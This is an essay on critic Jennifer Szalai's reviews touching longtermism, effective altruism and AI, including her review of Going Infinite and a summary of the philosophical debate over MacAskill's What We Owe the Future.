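# Jennifer Szalai's writing on longtermism, effective altruism and AI

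## Jennifer Szalai and what she wrote about What We Owe the Future

Jennifer Szalai is a Canadian-born critic who reviews nonfiction for The New York Times. *What We Owe the Future*, by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, is the best-known popular case for longtermism, a view in ethics about how much weight the distant future deserves. The book came out in August 2022, when Szalai had been a staff critic for more than four years. A review of it would be the obvious place to look for her opinion of longtermism, but none has turned up.

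Szalai has a degree from the University of Toronto, where she studied political science and peace and conflict studies, and a master's in international relations from the London School of Economics, according to *Reviewers & Critics*, an interview with her for Poets & Writers Magazine (Taeckens, 2021). Harper's Magazine hired her as a fact checker in 2001, and she left in 2010 as a senior editor. She joined the Times in 2012, according to *Jennifer Szalai*, a short biographical page from Georgetown University. She edited fiction and nonfiction reviews at the Times Book Review from 2014 to 2017 and became a staff critic in January 2018. Shelf Awareness' *Jennifer Szalai Is New NYT Nonfiction Critic* reported that the editor who announced the appointment expected her to cover politics, economics, science, technology and business, among other subjects, a range that includes books like MacAskill's.

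In 2021 the daily paper had three book critics. Szalai told Taeckens that each sent their editor a list of candidates about three months ahead, and that they revised the lists when two critics wanted the same book or one changed their mind. She skims many books each week. Once she commits to one, she reads it to the end, then goes over it again and types up notes. She thinks negative reviews can be worthwhile but agrees with her colleague Dwight Garner that a critic shouldn't tell readers to hate a book they have never heard of. She makes an exception for hyped books, because hype can turn a middling book that might have passed unnoticed into a "highly anticipated" one. She also describes criticism as a way of slowing down and thinking through a first reaction.

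### The book and its vocabulary

MacAskill helped to found effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find which ways of helping others do the most good. Its members compare charities, careers and causes, and much of this comparison uses expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. For example, if a project has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected value is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100 lives. On this measure, it beats a project that is certain to save 50. Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, explains that the movement relies on these calculations because the outcomes it cares about lie in the future, where nobody can measure them directly.

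In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes longtermism as the view that "positively influencing the longterm future is a key moral ..." (quoted by Baggini in *Save the Children’s Children*). He reserves the name "strong longtermism" for the claim that this is *the* key priority, not just *a* key priority.

The book starts from the premises that future people count, that there may be very many of them and that people alive now can affect how their lives go. MacAskill proposes helping them by making sure civilisation survives and by improving it, chiefly by changing its values. The threats to survival that worry him most are engineered pathogens and advanced AI whose goals diverge from human ones. His main historical example of changing values is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks was not economically inevitable and owed a great deal to one organised political campaign. He fears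 that advanced AI could lock in a single set of values for an extremely long time, which would make it urgent to improve those values first. He thinks career choice is the most important decision for individual readers, and that donations matter more than changes in what they buy.

### The record of Times coverage

The book's launch drew an unusual amount of press. One reader's list of the coverage, updated on 23 September 2022, had 32 articles, 21 podcast appearances and 8 other items. Two of the entries are from the Times: a guest essay by MacAskill, adapted from the book, and an episode of Ezra Klein's podcast on which he was the guest. The list includes no review by Szalai or any other Times critic.

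That is decent but not conclusive evidence, because the list was incomplete. A commenter pointed out that it omitted a highly critical review in Salon, and the compiler agreed that the review belonged on the list.

There is also a hint that the Times reviewed the book. In *What We Owe The Future*, an essay on the book for the magazine Asterisk, Piper lists the Times first among the outlets that had reviewed it, but she doesn't say who wrote the review. Her remark deserves some weight because she mentions the New Yorker's profile of MacAskill separately, so she was not lumping all the coverage together. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* is weaker evidence because it only includes the Times among the places that had "featured" MacAskill and the book, which would be true even if the Times had published nothing but the guest essay.

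Even if Piper is right, Szalai may not have been the reviewer. The Book Review, where she used to work, also commissions reviews from outside writers, so someone who was never on the staff could have written a Times review. An August 2022 review under her name may exist, but there is currently no basis for crediting her with one.

If Szalai never wrote about the book, that would not indicate her opinion of it. Before the pandemic she received thirty to fifty advance copies a week, she told Taeckens, and she wrote one review a week, usually of a single book, so she passed over nearly everything publishers sent her.

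## The expected-value argument for future people and its critics

Philosophers and reviewers disagreed sharply about the reasoning in *What We Owe the Future*. There is no confirmation that Szalai made any of their arguments.

MacAskill supports his first premise, that future people count, with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a hiker drops glass on a trail and a child later cuts herself on it. MacAskill thinks it makes no difference whether the injury happens in a week or in a century, as Plant (2023) recounts in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*.

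The second premise, that there could be very many future people, rests mostly on multiplying population size by how long humanity might last. In *The New Moral Mathematics*, a review for the Boston Review, Kieran Setiya supposes that humanity lasts another million years, which is typical for a mammal species, at a tenth of its current population. That gives 8 trillion more people. MacAskill's own illustration gives a far larger figure, 50 quadrillion people, if the population holds steady for 500 million years.

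The third premise, that we can make future people's lives go better, needs evidence about what people can change. MacAskill assesses a possible change by multiplying its significance (how much better or worse it makes things while it lasts), persistence (how long it lasts) and contingency (whether it would have happened anyway).

### From the premises to a priority

Plant objects that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Philosophers matter too, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but nobody infers that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. The argument also needs a way to compare the good we could do for future people with the good we could do for anyone else, which expected value provides.

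To use invented numbers, suppose 10 trillion people will live in the future if humanity avoids extinction, and a project would cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion. In expectation, the project saves 10 trillion × 1/1,000,000,000 = 10,000 lives. If the same money could save 100 people for certain, the extinction project has 100 times the expected benefit, although it will almost certainly make no difference.

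Setiya gives a harsher version, in which someone can either save a million lives today or reduce the probability of extinction by 0.0001 percent. With 8 trillion lives at stake, the second option is worth 8 million lives in expectation, so a utilitarian should let the million die. MacAskill and Hilary Greaves make a similar argument in their 2021 paper on strong longtermism. In the podcast episode *#18 David Thorstad*, Pierson and Gibert explain that, on the paper's figures, reducing the probability of extinction by even one millionth of one percentage point saves far more lives in expectation than malaria nets do.

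"Saves" is ambiguous in all these calculations. Nearly all of the 10,000 are people who would otherwise never be born, and it is not obvious that bringing them into existence counts as a benefit.

### Whether extra lives make the world better

Population ethics is about how to value outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist. Many people have what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality. They think making people happy is good, but creating extra happy people is neither good nor bad in itself. *Neutrality about creating good lives* (Steele 2022) quotes the core of Setiya's objection, that if neutrality is right, "the longtermist's mathematics rest on a mistake".

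In the invented example, neutrality about creating new people reverses the result. Only the danger to the roughly 8 billion people already alive then counts. A one-in-a-billion cut in that danger saves 8 lives in expectation, so saving 100 for certain is better.

Setiya also uses a comparison from Parfit between world peace, the death of 99 percent of humanity, and extinction. Many people think the step from peace to the death of 99 percent is the bigger loss. For a longtermist, the step from there to extinction is much bigger, because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction also rules out trillions of later lives. Setiya doesn't deny that those lives would be good. In a passage that City Journal quotes, he says we should welcome a person's existence once they are born, but that this doesn't mean we should have seen it as an improvement beforehand. City Journal's reviewer asks how adding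 something good, with nothing bad attached, could fail to be an improvement.

Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, retells MacAskill's argument against neutrality, the view that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad. The argument starts with a child whose medical condition would be so terrible that it would be wrong to have the child. If the condition were made gradually milder, having the child would at some point be exactly neutral. It is better to have a healthy child than a child with this mild condition, which is why a pregnant woman would correct a vitamin deficiency. Having the healthy child is therefore better than neutral, so it must be good. MacAskill also cites a survey, which *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* discusses, in which people felt as positive about creating a happy person as they felt negative about creating an unhappy one.

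The argument about the child works if "neutral" means "exactly as good as having no child". Defenders of neutrality can say instead that having the child and having no child are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Then the world with the healthy child can be better than the world with the sick one, while neither is better or worse than the world with no child.

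This makes neutrality "greedy", a problem Steele takes from the philosopher John Broome. Adding a neutral life can cancel out a loss to someone else. Suppose two people have welfare levels of 3 and 4. Adding a third person at level 1 is neutral, so (3, 4, 1) is not worse than (3, 4). But (3, 3, 3) is better than (3, 4, 1), because it has a higher total and more equality. So (3, 3, 3) can't be worse than (3, 4), even though one of the original people is worse off and neither is better off.

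Extra lives can neutralize gains in the same way. Steele thinks that, on this view, world peace plausibly isn't better than extinction, even though peace would be a huge gain for people who already exist. She concludes that neutrality doesn't avoid longtermism, though some version of it may still be defensible.

Richard Chappell, another philosopher, replies to Setiya in *Puzzles for everyone*. He says that neutrality implies that utopia is no better than a barren rock, and that a good enough party for existing people could make up for there being no one after them. He adds that nobody is neutral about extra happy years in their own life. He also accuses Setiya of presenting a false choice between neutrality and total utilitarianism, since there are intermediate views on which only sufficiently good lives make the world better. He admits that these views have serious problems too.

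MacAskill ends up close to the Total View, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it. The Total View implies the "repugnant conclusion" that for any population of people with good lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. MacAskill and 28 other philosophers signed a statement that implying this conclusion isn't a decisive reason to reject a theory. Alexander is unconvinced, and would rather deny that creating happy people is praiseworthy.

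Setiya's objection seems to show that the premises are controversial. Plant makes the same complaint, noting that MacAskill defends the Total View in about four pages and that philosophers still disagree deeply about it. It is less clear whether the objection defeats longtermism. MacAskill says that someone who accepts neutrality might care more about making the future good than about making it long, and that priority would still support much of his programme.

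Even that part faces a difficulty because, as Plant observes, what we do now changes who will exist. If a policy means that Bob is born instead of Angela, and Bob has a happier life than she would have had, the policy hasn't made anyone's life go better. MacAskill can call the outcome better for the world, but then he is relying on the Total View again.

### How long the future lasts

The invented example also assumes that 10 trillion people will follow if humanity gets past the present danger. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, challenges this kind of assumption in *High risk, low reward*, published in Philosophy and Public Affairs. He grants expected value and the Total View for the sake of argument. He targets a pair of beliefs that often go together: that existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects) is very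 high, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

He starts with a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century is worth v if humanity survives it, the risk of catastrophe is r in every century, and nothing of value follows a catastrophe. The expected value of the future is then

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

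Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for later ones, a total of v/r. The expected gain is therefore f × r × v/r = f × v, which does not depend on the level of risk.

With r = 20% and f = 10%, the risk falls from 20% to 18%. Survival becomes two percentage points more likely and is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v, a tenth of the value of one century. If the risk starts at 2%, survival becomes 0.2 percentage points more likely and is worth 50v, so the gain is still 0.1v. The gains are equal because a higher starting risk makes the reduction larger but the expected future less valuable.

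A cut in risk of a fixed size saves fewer lives in expectation when the risk is high. In the invented example, if each century contains 10 billion lives and the risk is a constant 0.1% per century, survival brings an expected 1,000 centuries, or 10 trillion lives, and a one-in-a-billion cut saves 10,000 of them in expectation, as before. If the risk is 20%, survival brings an expected five centuries, or 50 billion lives, and the same cut saves 50, so saving 100 for certain is again the better option.

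Thorstad then tries more generous assumptions, keeping r at 20% and f at 10%. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, the gain is 0.5v. If it grows with the square of time, the gain is 4.5v. If we could cut the risk by a tenth in every future century, the gain would still be only five-ninths of v. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, a blog post about the paper, Thorstad suggests that people who make alarming predictions to promote work on existential risk may have been helping their opponents.

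The natural reply is that the risk won't stay the same. Perhaps humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", and will become much safer if it survives the next few centuries. Thorstad works this out too. His results for a 10% cut in this century's risk, with r = 20% while the danger lasts, are:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
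|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

So the reply can work only if the danger is brief and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with a person who faces the same daily odds for a year. The first should put a lot of effort into surviving, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

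Thorstad doubts that the danger will be brief. If new technology made the present dangerous, later technology could make the future more dangerous. He thinks one of the best arguments for such a "time of perils" is Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies spend more on safety because they have more to lose. But in Aschenbrenner's model risk comes from consumption, while most people who think risk is high blame technology. The main results also rely on the assumption that societies allocate resources optimally. Thorstad doesn't address the argument that AI could end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity, because he considers it too large for the paper.

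*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* has what looks like the best answer. To keep the expected value low, one has to think there is almost no chance that risk ever falls to nearly zero, not just that a time of perils is unlikely. If there is a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to one in a million per century, Thorstad's formula values a 10% cut in this century's risk at about 16,000v in that scenario, or about 160v after multiplying by 1%. It is hard to be confident enough to rule that scenario out. But nearly all the expected value then comes from a scenario that is 99% likely to be false.

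A newer challenge concerns what happens after a disaster that falls short of extinction. Alexandrie and Eden address this in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), which they describe in *Summary thread*. They compare the percentage of future lives lost because of a disaster with the percentage of current lives lost. For extinction, both are 100%. If a disaster kills 10% of people and the population never recovers, about 10% of future lives are lost too, so preventing it saves about as many future lives per current life saved as preventing extinction does.

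Extinction is special, then, only if the population would at least partly recover from lesser disasters. Alexandrie and Eden examine three population models. Only the Malthusian model guarantees a recovery after a disaster that kills people but leaves capital intact, and none does if the disaster destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion. This is a problem for Parfit's comparison, which treats the death of 99 percent of people as a temporary setback. But it shows only that recovery isn't guaranteed, not that it is unlikely.

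### Tiny probabilities

Someone could accept the values and the numbers and still refuse to give up 100 certain lives for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving far more. Decision theorists use the term "fanaticism" for letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any certain, modest good. Expected-value reasoning leads to fanaticism because a large enough payoff can make up for any probability, however small. Alexander mentions that if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster and lasted a billion years, there could be 10³² people. A project with a 1 in 10²⁸ chance of saving them all would then save 10,000 lives in expectation.

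Rules that avoid this seemingly absurd result have problems of their own. Chappell describes a result by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpleasant features. It may be reckless, as expected value is. It may be timid, sometimes requiring people to pass up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may violate transitivity, so that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A isn't better than C. Chappell argues that critics of utilitarianism face this problem too.

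The other reply is that longtermists don't need to rely on tiny probabilities, because the risks they worry about are substantial. Alexander thinks MacAskill would say that we have about a 1% chance of affecting the far future, not a one-in-a-hundred-million chance. Piper reports that MacAskill puts the chance of losing control of the future to AI at around 3% this century. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Beckstead as saying that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

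This helps, but a decision depends on how much a particular action changes the risk, which none of these figures measures. If the risk is 3% and a project removes a thousandth of it, the project has a 3 in 100,000 chance of making the difference. That chance is small but far larger than 1 in 10²⁸, and people take precautions against ordinary dangers at similar odds. A single donor's share might be far smaller.

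The replies are also in tension. Longtermists can answer the charge of fanaticism by citing high estimates of risk, but on Thorstad's model, high risk also shortens the expected future that makes the stakes so large. Longtermists who give this answer therefore need at least a reasonable chance that the risk will fall later.

Another question is whether anyone can push the far future in the right direction. Piper says that when she talks to people who work on cash transfers or clean water, they doubt that we can predictably help future people, but almost never say that future people don't matter. She asks what share of the people who tried to shape the distant future succeeded, and thinks MacAskill too often settles for showing that success is possible. Plant guesses, generously, that the early abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner than it would otherwise have ended, which would be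 magnificent but far short of a million years.

Piper's own answer is to focus on preventing extinction in the next century, where there are concrete things to do, such as making better protective equipment and monitoring wastewater for new diseases.

### How much the book relies on the arithmetic

The book relies on this argument less than the invented example might suggest. Reich and Manuali, in *The Long, Long, Long Run*, say that MacAskill directs readers towards a few considerations with very high expected value, such as AI safety and preventing extinction. But Alexander says MacAskill carefully avoids explicit arguments from tiny chances of vast payoffs. Piper agrees and says she happens to know that he doesn't believe in pursuing one-in-a-billion chances. She still thinks readers could easily conclude that such chances are worth pursuing, because he conveys the size of the future so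 well and says so little about the odds of changing it.

Reich and Manuali are less forgiving. They point to a 2019 draft in which Greaves and MacAskill wrote that we can often ignore an action's effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years, except to break ties. Greaves and MacAskill later removed the passage, and MacAskill told a reporter that they worried it was misleading. In the book he defends only the weaker form of longtermism and leaves the strong form to an appendix. Reich and Manuali think he did this for public relations. In a 2019 forum post, MacAskill did favour the weaker definition partly because more people would find it attractive. The post is good evidence that he chose his terms with an audience in mind, but weaker evidence of deception, since he states the difference plainly in the appendix.

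Other reviewers disliked the mathematical approach itself. City Journal quotes the philosopher Regina Rini, who called the book "more clever than wise". The magazine's own reviewer defends the calculations, arguing that societies already have to make them, as they did during the pandemic when they weighed children's learning loss against deaths.

It is also unclear how much the arithmetic matters in practice. A 1% chance that everyone dies this century means 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, which is reason enough to act without counting anyone unborn. Plant, Alexander, and Reich and Manuali all say that most of MacAskill's priorities make sense on ordinary grounds. Alexander adds that longtermism and concern for the present rarely lead to different answers. Eli Lifland, whose reply Alexander discusses, thinks they sometimes do, and that one needs longtermism to put existential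 risk robustly ahead of other causes.

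## Her reviews of Going Infinite and of books on AI

Szalai did review *Going Infinite*, a book about the prominent effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, the year after MacAskill's book came out. Bankman-Fried was for a time the most famous example of earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. After college he worked at Jane Street, a quantitative trading firm. In 2017 he co-founded Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrency, and in 2019 he built FTX, an exchange for crypto futures. His businesses collapsed in November 2022, after FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money and it could not pay them all. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

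The journalist Michael Lewis had been visiting Bankman-Fried in the Bahamas for months before FTX collapsed. *Going Infinite*, his book about Bankman-Fried, came out on 3 October 2023, the day jury selection was due to begin. Szalai's review, *Even Michael Lewis Can’t Make a Hero Out of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), appeared in The New York Times the day before, so she wrote it without hearing any of the trial testimony. Later that month, the Indian newspaper Business Standard ran a shorter version under her name, *Bankman-Fried* (2023).

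### Lewis and his missing hero

Szalai thinks a Michael Lewis book needs an unsung hero, such as a dedicated public servant, an unconventional baseball manager or an investor who sees through the hype. Even his first book, *Liar's Poker*, which is full of bad behaviour on Wall Street, has the young Lewis, who gives up finance for journalism. Bankman-Fried was supposed to be the next hero. A friend who was about to close a deal with Bankman-Fried asked Lewis to look into him, and after one meeting at the end of 2021, Lewis told the friend to go ahead.

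Szalai takes the exclamation marks in Lewis's story as a sign that he has some idea how foolish his advice now looks. She complains that he doesn't show the same hindsight in the rest of the book, where she finds "zombie traces of the old unsung hero project" that he should have dropped after the collapse.

Her main evidence is Lewis's claim that, even in late October 2022, someone could have ransacked the company's "jungle huts" without getting "the faintest sense that anything was amiss". She answers that in an April 2022 interview with Matt Levine of Bloomberg, Bankman-Fried came close to admitting that the crypto industry was like a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. A crypto crash had also begun earlier that year.

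This is a good reply to anyone who says there was no reason for suspicion, but it is less decisive against Lewis's sentence, which is about what a visitor could have found on the premises. The interview and the crash were warnings about the industry and the market, but neither showed that FTX was misusing its customers' money. Still, Szalai's point is that Lewis had "a front-row seat" and apparently saw nothing, and a writer who had heard that interview might have asked harder questions.

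In the full Times review she also compares the book with *Number Go Up*, by the journalist Zeke Faux. She calls Faux's view of crypto "shrewdly skeptical" and Lewis's book "stubbornly credulous". The comparison is one sentence in brackets, and she doesn't discuss what Faux found.

Szalai gives other examples of how little seems to surprise Lewis. He reports that Bankman-Fried planned to give Mitch McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader, $15–30 million to defeat candidates close to Donald Trump. Szalai can't believe that Lewis lets this pass as a plan to save democracy. She is also baffled by his ending, about a guard dog that Bankman-Fried's parents bought. The dog would kill when given commands in German, which the parents had learned but their son hadn't. Lewis writes that being eaten by his own guard dog would have been typical of Bankman-Fried. Szalai asks whether the dog is a metaphor,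 a joke or a stand-in for the former employees who were expected to testify.

Lewis partly defends himself in the book, saying that he would "poke and prod" Bankman-Fried about what had happened and always come away having learned less than he needed to know. He also quotes former employees who felt betrayed. One says Bankman-Fried tried to make her believe the missing money was an accounting error, and another says he let them "go out and lie" for him. Szalai acknowledges this, but thinks Lewis gives Bankman-Fried ample room for his own theories and includes his critics only occasionally. In her view, Lewis wrote as a fly on the wall, which is fine for most subjects but not for a billionaire charged with defrauding people who trusted him.

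Szalai ends her review with Christina Rolle, the chief financial regulator in the Bahamas, who said of Bankman-Fried, "I don't think he knows why people don't trust him". Rolle added that it wasn't hard to see he was playing people like a board game. The ending is effective, but Rolle said this to Lewis, who had collected some of the best evidence against his subject. The fault Szalai finds in Lewis is therefore mostly one of judgment and proportion. She attributes it to his temperament, saying he knows how to write a happy story but not a tragic one.

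### Effective altruism as part of the image

Szalai's review describes effective altruism as part of how Bankman-Fried presented himself. She says he had spent years cultivating the image of "a different kind of crypto guy", who avoided animal products for the planet's sake and slept on a beanbag at work because comfort didn't matter to him. As an effective altruist, he had founded FTX to earn huge sums to give away. She says the contrast between his grand ambitions and his scruffy appearance became part of his brand, "burnished by his supposed do-gooder intentions".

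The word "supposed" suggests that she doubts his sincerity, but she doesn't try to settle the question. His sincerity affects what the scandal can show about the movement. If he only pretended to believe in effective altruism, his crimes are evidence that it was useful as a disguise. If he meant it, they might be evidence that its ideas can encourage recklessness or fraud, though one man's conduct would be weak evidence for that.

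Szalai mentions existential risk in only one sentence of her review of *Going Infinite*. She writes that when Bankman-Fried first met Lewis, he said he needed "infinity dollars" to address such risks, and she gives an apocalypse started by AI as an example. She doesn't say whether she thinks that could happen.

Szalai doesn't go on from the phrase to ask whether Bankman-Fried ran his companies on expected-value reasoning, and the review contains no argument against such reasoning or longtermism. Under expected-value reasoning, someone who thinks each extra dollar does as much good as the last has a reason to keep gambling for more. Suppose he can repeatedly stake everything on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling his money and a 49% chance of losing it all. Each bet raises his expected wealth by 2%, and ten in a row raise it by about 22%, but the chance that he has any money left after ten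 is about 0.1%.

She comes closest to criticising the movement's ethics in a passage that Business Standard cut. In the Times version, she says Bankman-Fried cares a lot about "humanity" but little about individual humans, and quotes him saying, "I guess I should care the same amount about everyone". She lists this alongside his contempt for Shakespeare and his view that fault is "just a construct of human society".

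Szalai presents Bankman-Fried's coldness as a trait of his and doesn't blame the principle that everyone's interests matter equally, which many effective altruists would agree with. Someone can accept that principle and still care a great deal about the people in front of him, so the coldness could be Bankman-Fried's own.

### Books on technology and the future

I found no review by Szalai of a book wholly about AI. The closest is her April 2025 Times review of *More Everything Forever* (2025), by the science journalist Adam Becker, about the futures that technology billionaires want. Becker criticizes Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman, among others. He says they want a future in which trillions of people live in space, practically immortal and served by superintelligent AIs, and he argues that there is no good evidence that this will happen or that it should.

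He is just as dismissive of the fear that a rogue AI will exterminate humanity. He thinks it comes from the same obsessions and draws effort away from real problems such as climate change. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *More Everything Forever*, he argues against Musk's plan to save humanity by settling Mars, saying that the planet's cold, low gravity and lack of oxygen and water mean fixing Earth will always be the better option. That is a strong argument against replacing Earth, but a weaker one against a second settlement in case Earth is lost.

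Becker also would not refute longtermism by showing that people will never live in space, since Setiya's 8 trillion future people could all live on Earth. Becker's doubts about AI are more of a threat to longtermists' practical priorities, because many longtermists rank AI at or near the top.

Szalai called Becker's book "smart and wonderfully readable". In the passage that his publisher quotes, she says the book combines sharp criticism with "a resolute call for compassion", and that Becker wants readers to think less about distant galaxies and more about "our own fragile planet and the frail humans around us".

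The praise is clearly hers, but publishers choose the most favorable sentences, so the quotation is poor evidence about any reservations she had. It also doesn't show whether she shares Becker's view of AI risk, since a reviewer can admire a book's style and sympathies without accepting its forecasts. As in the Lewis review, she seems interested in whether people with grand plans for humanity notice the individuals near them.

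Effective altruists have replied to Becker, but not to Szalai. The Effective Altruism Forum post *More Everything Forever—a new book critique of EA* contains notes on the fourth chapter, "The Ethicist at the End of the Universe", where Becker mainly discusses the movement. Its writer expected a familiar left-wing critique of what opponents call "TESCREAL", an acronym for a cluster of futurist movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and says the book matched that expectation. That may be a fair description of the book, but it doesn't show that Becker's criticism is wrong.

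A year later Szalai reviewed *Muskism* (2026), a book by Slobodian and Tarnoff that is partly about AI. They treat Musk as the representative of a worldview, much as earlier writers used Henry Ford's name for "Fordism". According to Kirkus Reviews, they think Fordism spread the gains of modernisation widely, whereas Muskism means wealth for a few and political and economic domination, through Musk's rockets, satellites, social network and AI chatbot, Grok.

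Szalai says Slobodian and Tarnoff see little to gain from "peering into Musk's soul", and that they "skillfully guide us" from his childhood in apartheid South Africa through the decades when he made his fortune. Their approach is nearly the opposite of Lewis's, which depended on long access to one man and his explanations of himself. The Financial Times was less impressed and thought they had oversimplified. In her quoted remarks, Szalai discusses how the book works and takes no position on the dangers of AI.

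Two older reviews are about technology more broadly. *The genius who saw tomorrow* (Szalai, 2022) reviews Ananyo Bhattacharya's biography of John von Neumann, the mathematician who played an essential role in developing computing and the atom bomb. Szalai notes that von Neumann took a "coolly analytical approach" to situations ranging from bluffing in poker to nuclear annihilation. Von Neumann's book on game theory, written with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, also contains the classic argument that a rational person maximises expected utility, which is closely related to the reasoning longtermists use. Szalai's stated ambivalence was about Bhattacharya's skill at teasing apart dense scientific ideas, and calling von Neumann's approach cool is not an objection to it.

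The other review, from 2019, was of a book by Shoshana Zuboff, a critic of how technology companies exploit personal data. Szalai doesn't automatically approve of books that attack Silicon Valley, and she thought Zuboff's metaphors could become overheated. She called a long comparison of technology executives to Spanish conquistadors "frankly ridiculous".

There may be more such reviews. Business Standard lists 18 of her reviews from January 2019 to August 2024, and none is of a book about AI. But the list leaves out most of her work, since at her usual rate of about one review a week she would have written well over 200 in that time. Its only entry from August 2022, the month *What We Owe the Future* came out, is a review of Justin Gregg's book about humans and other animals.
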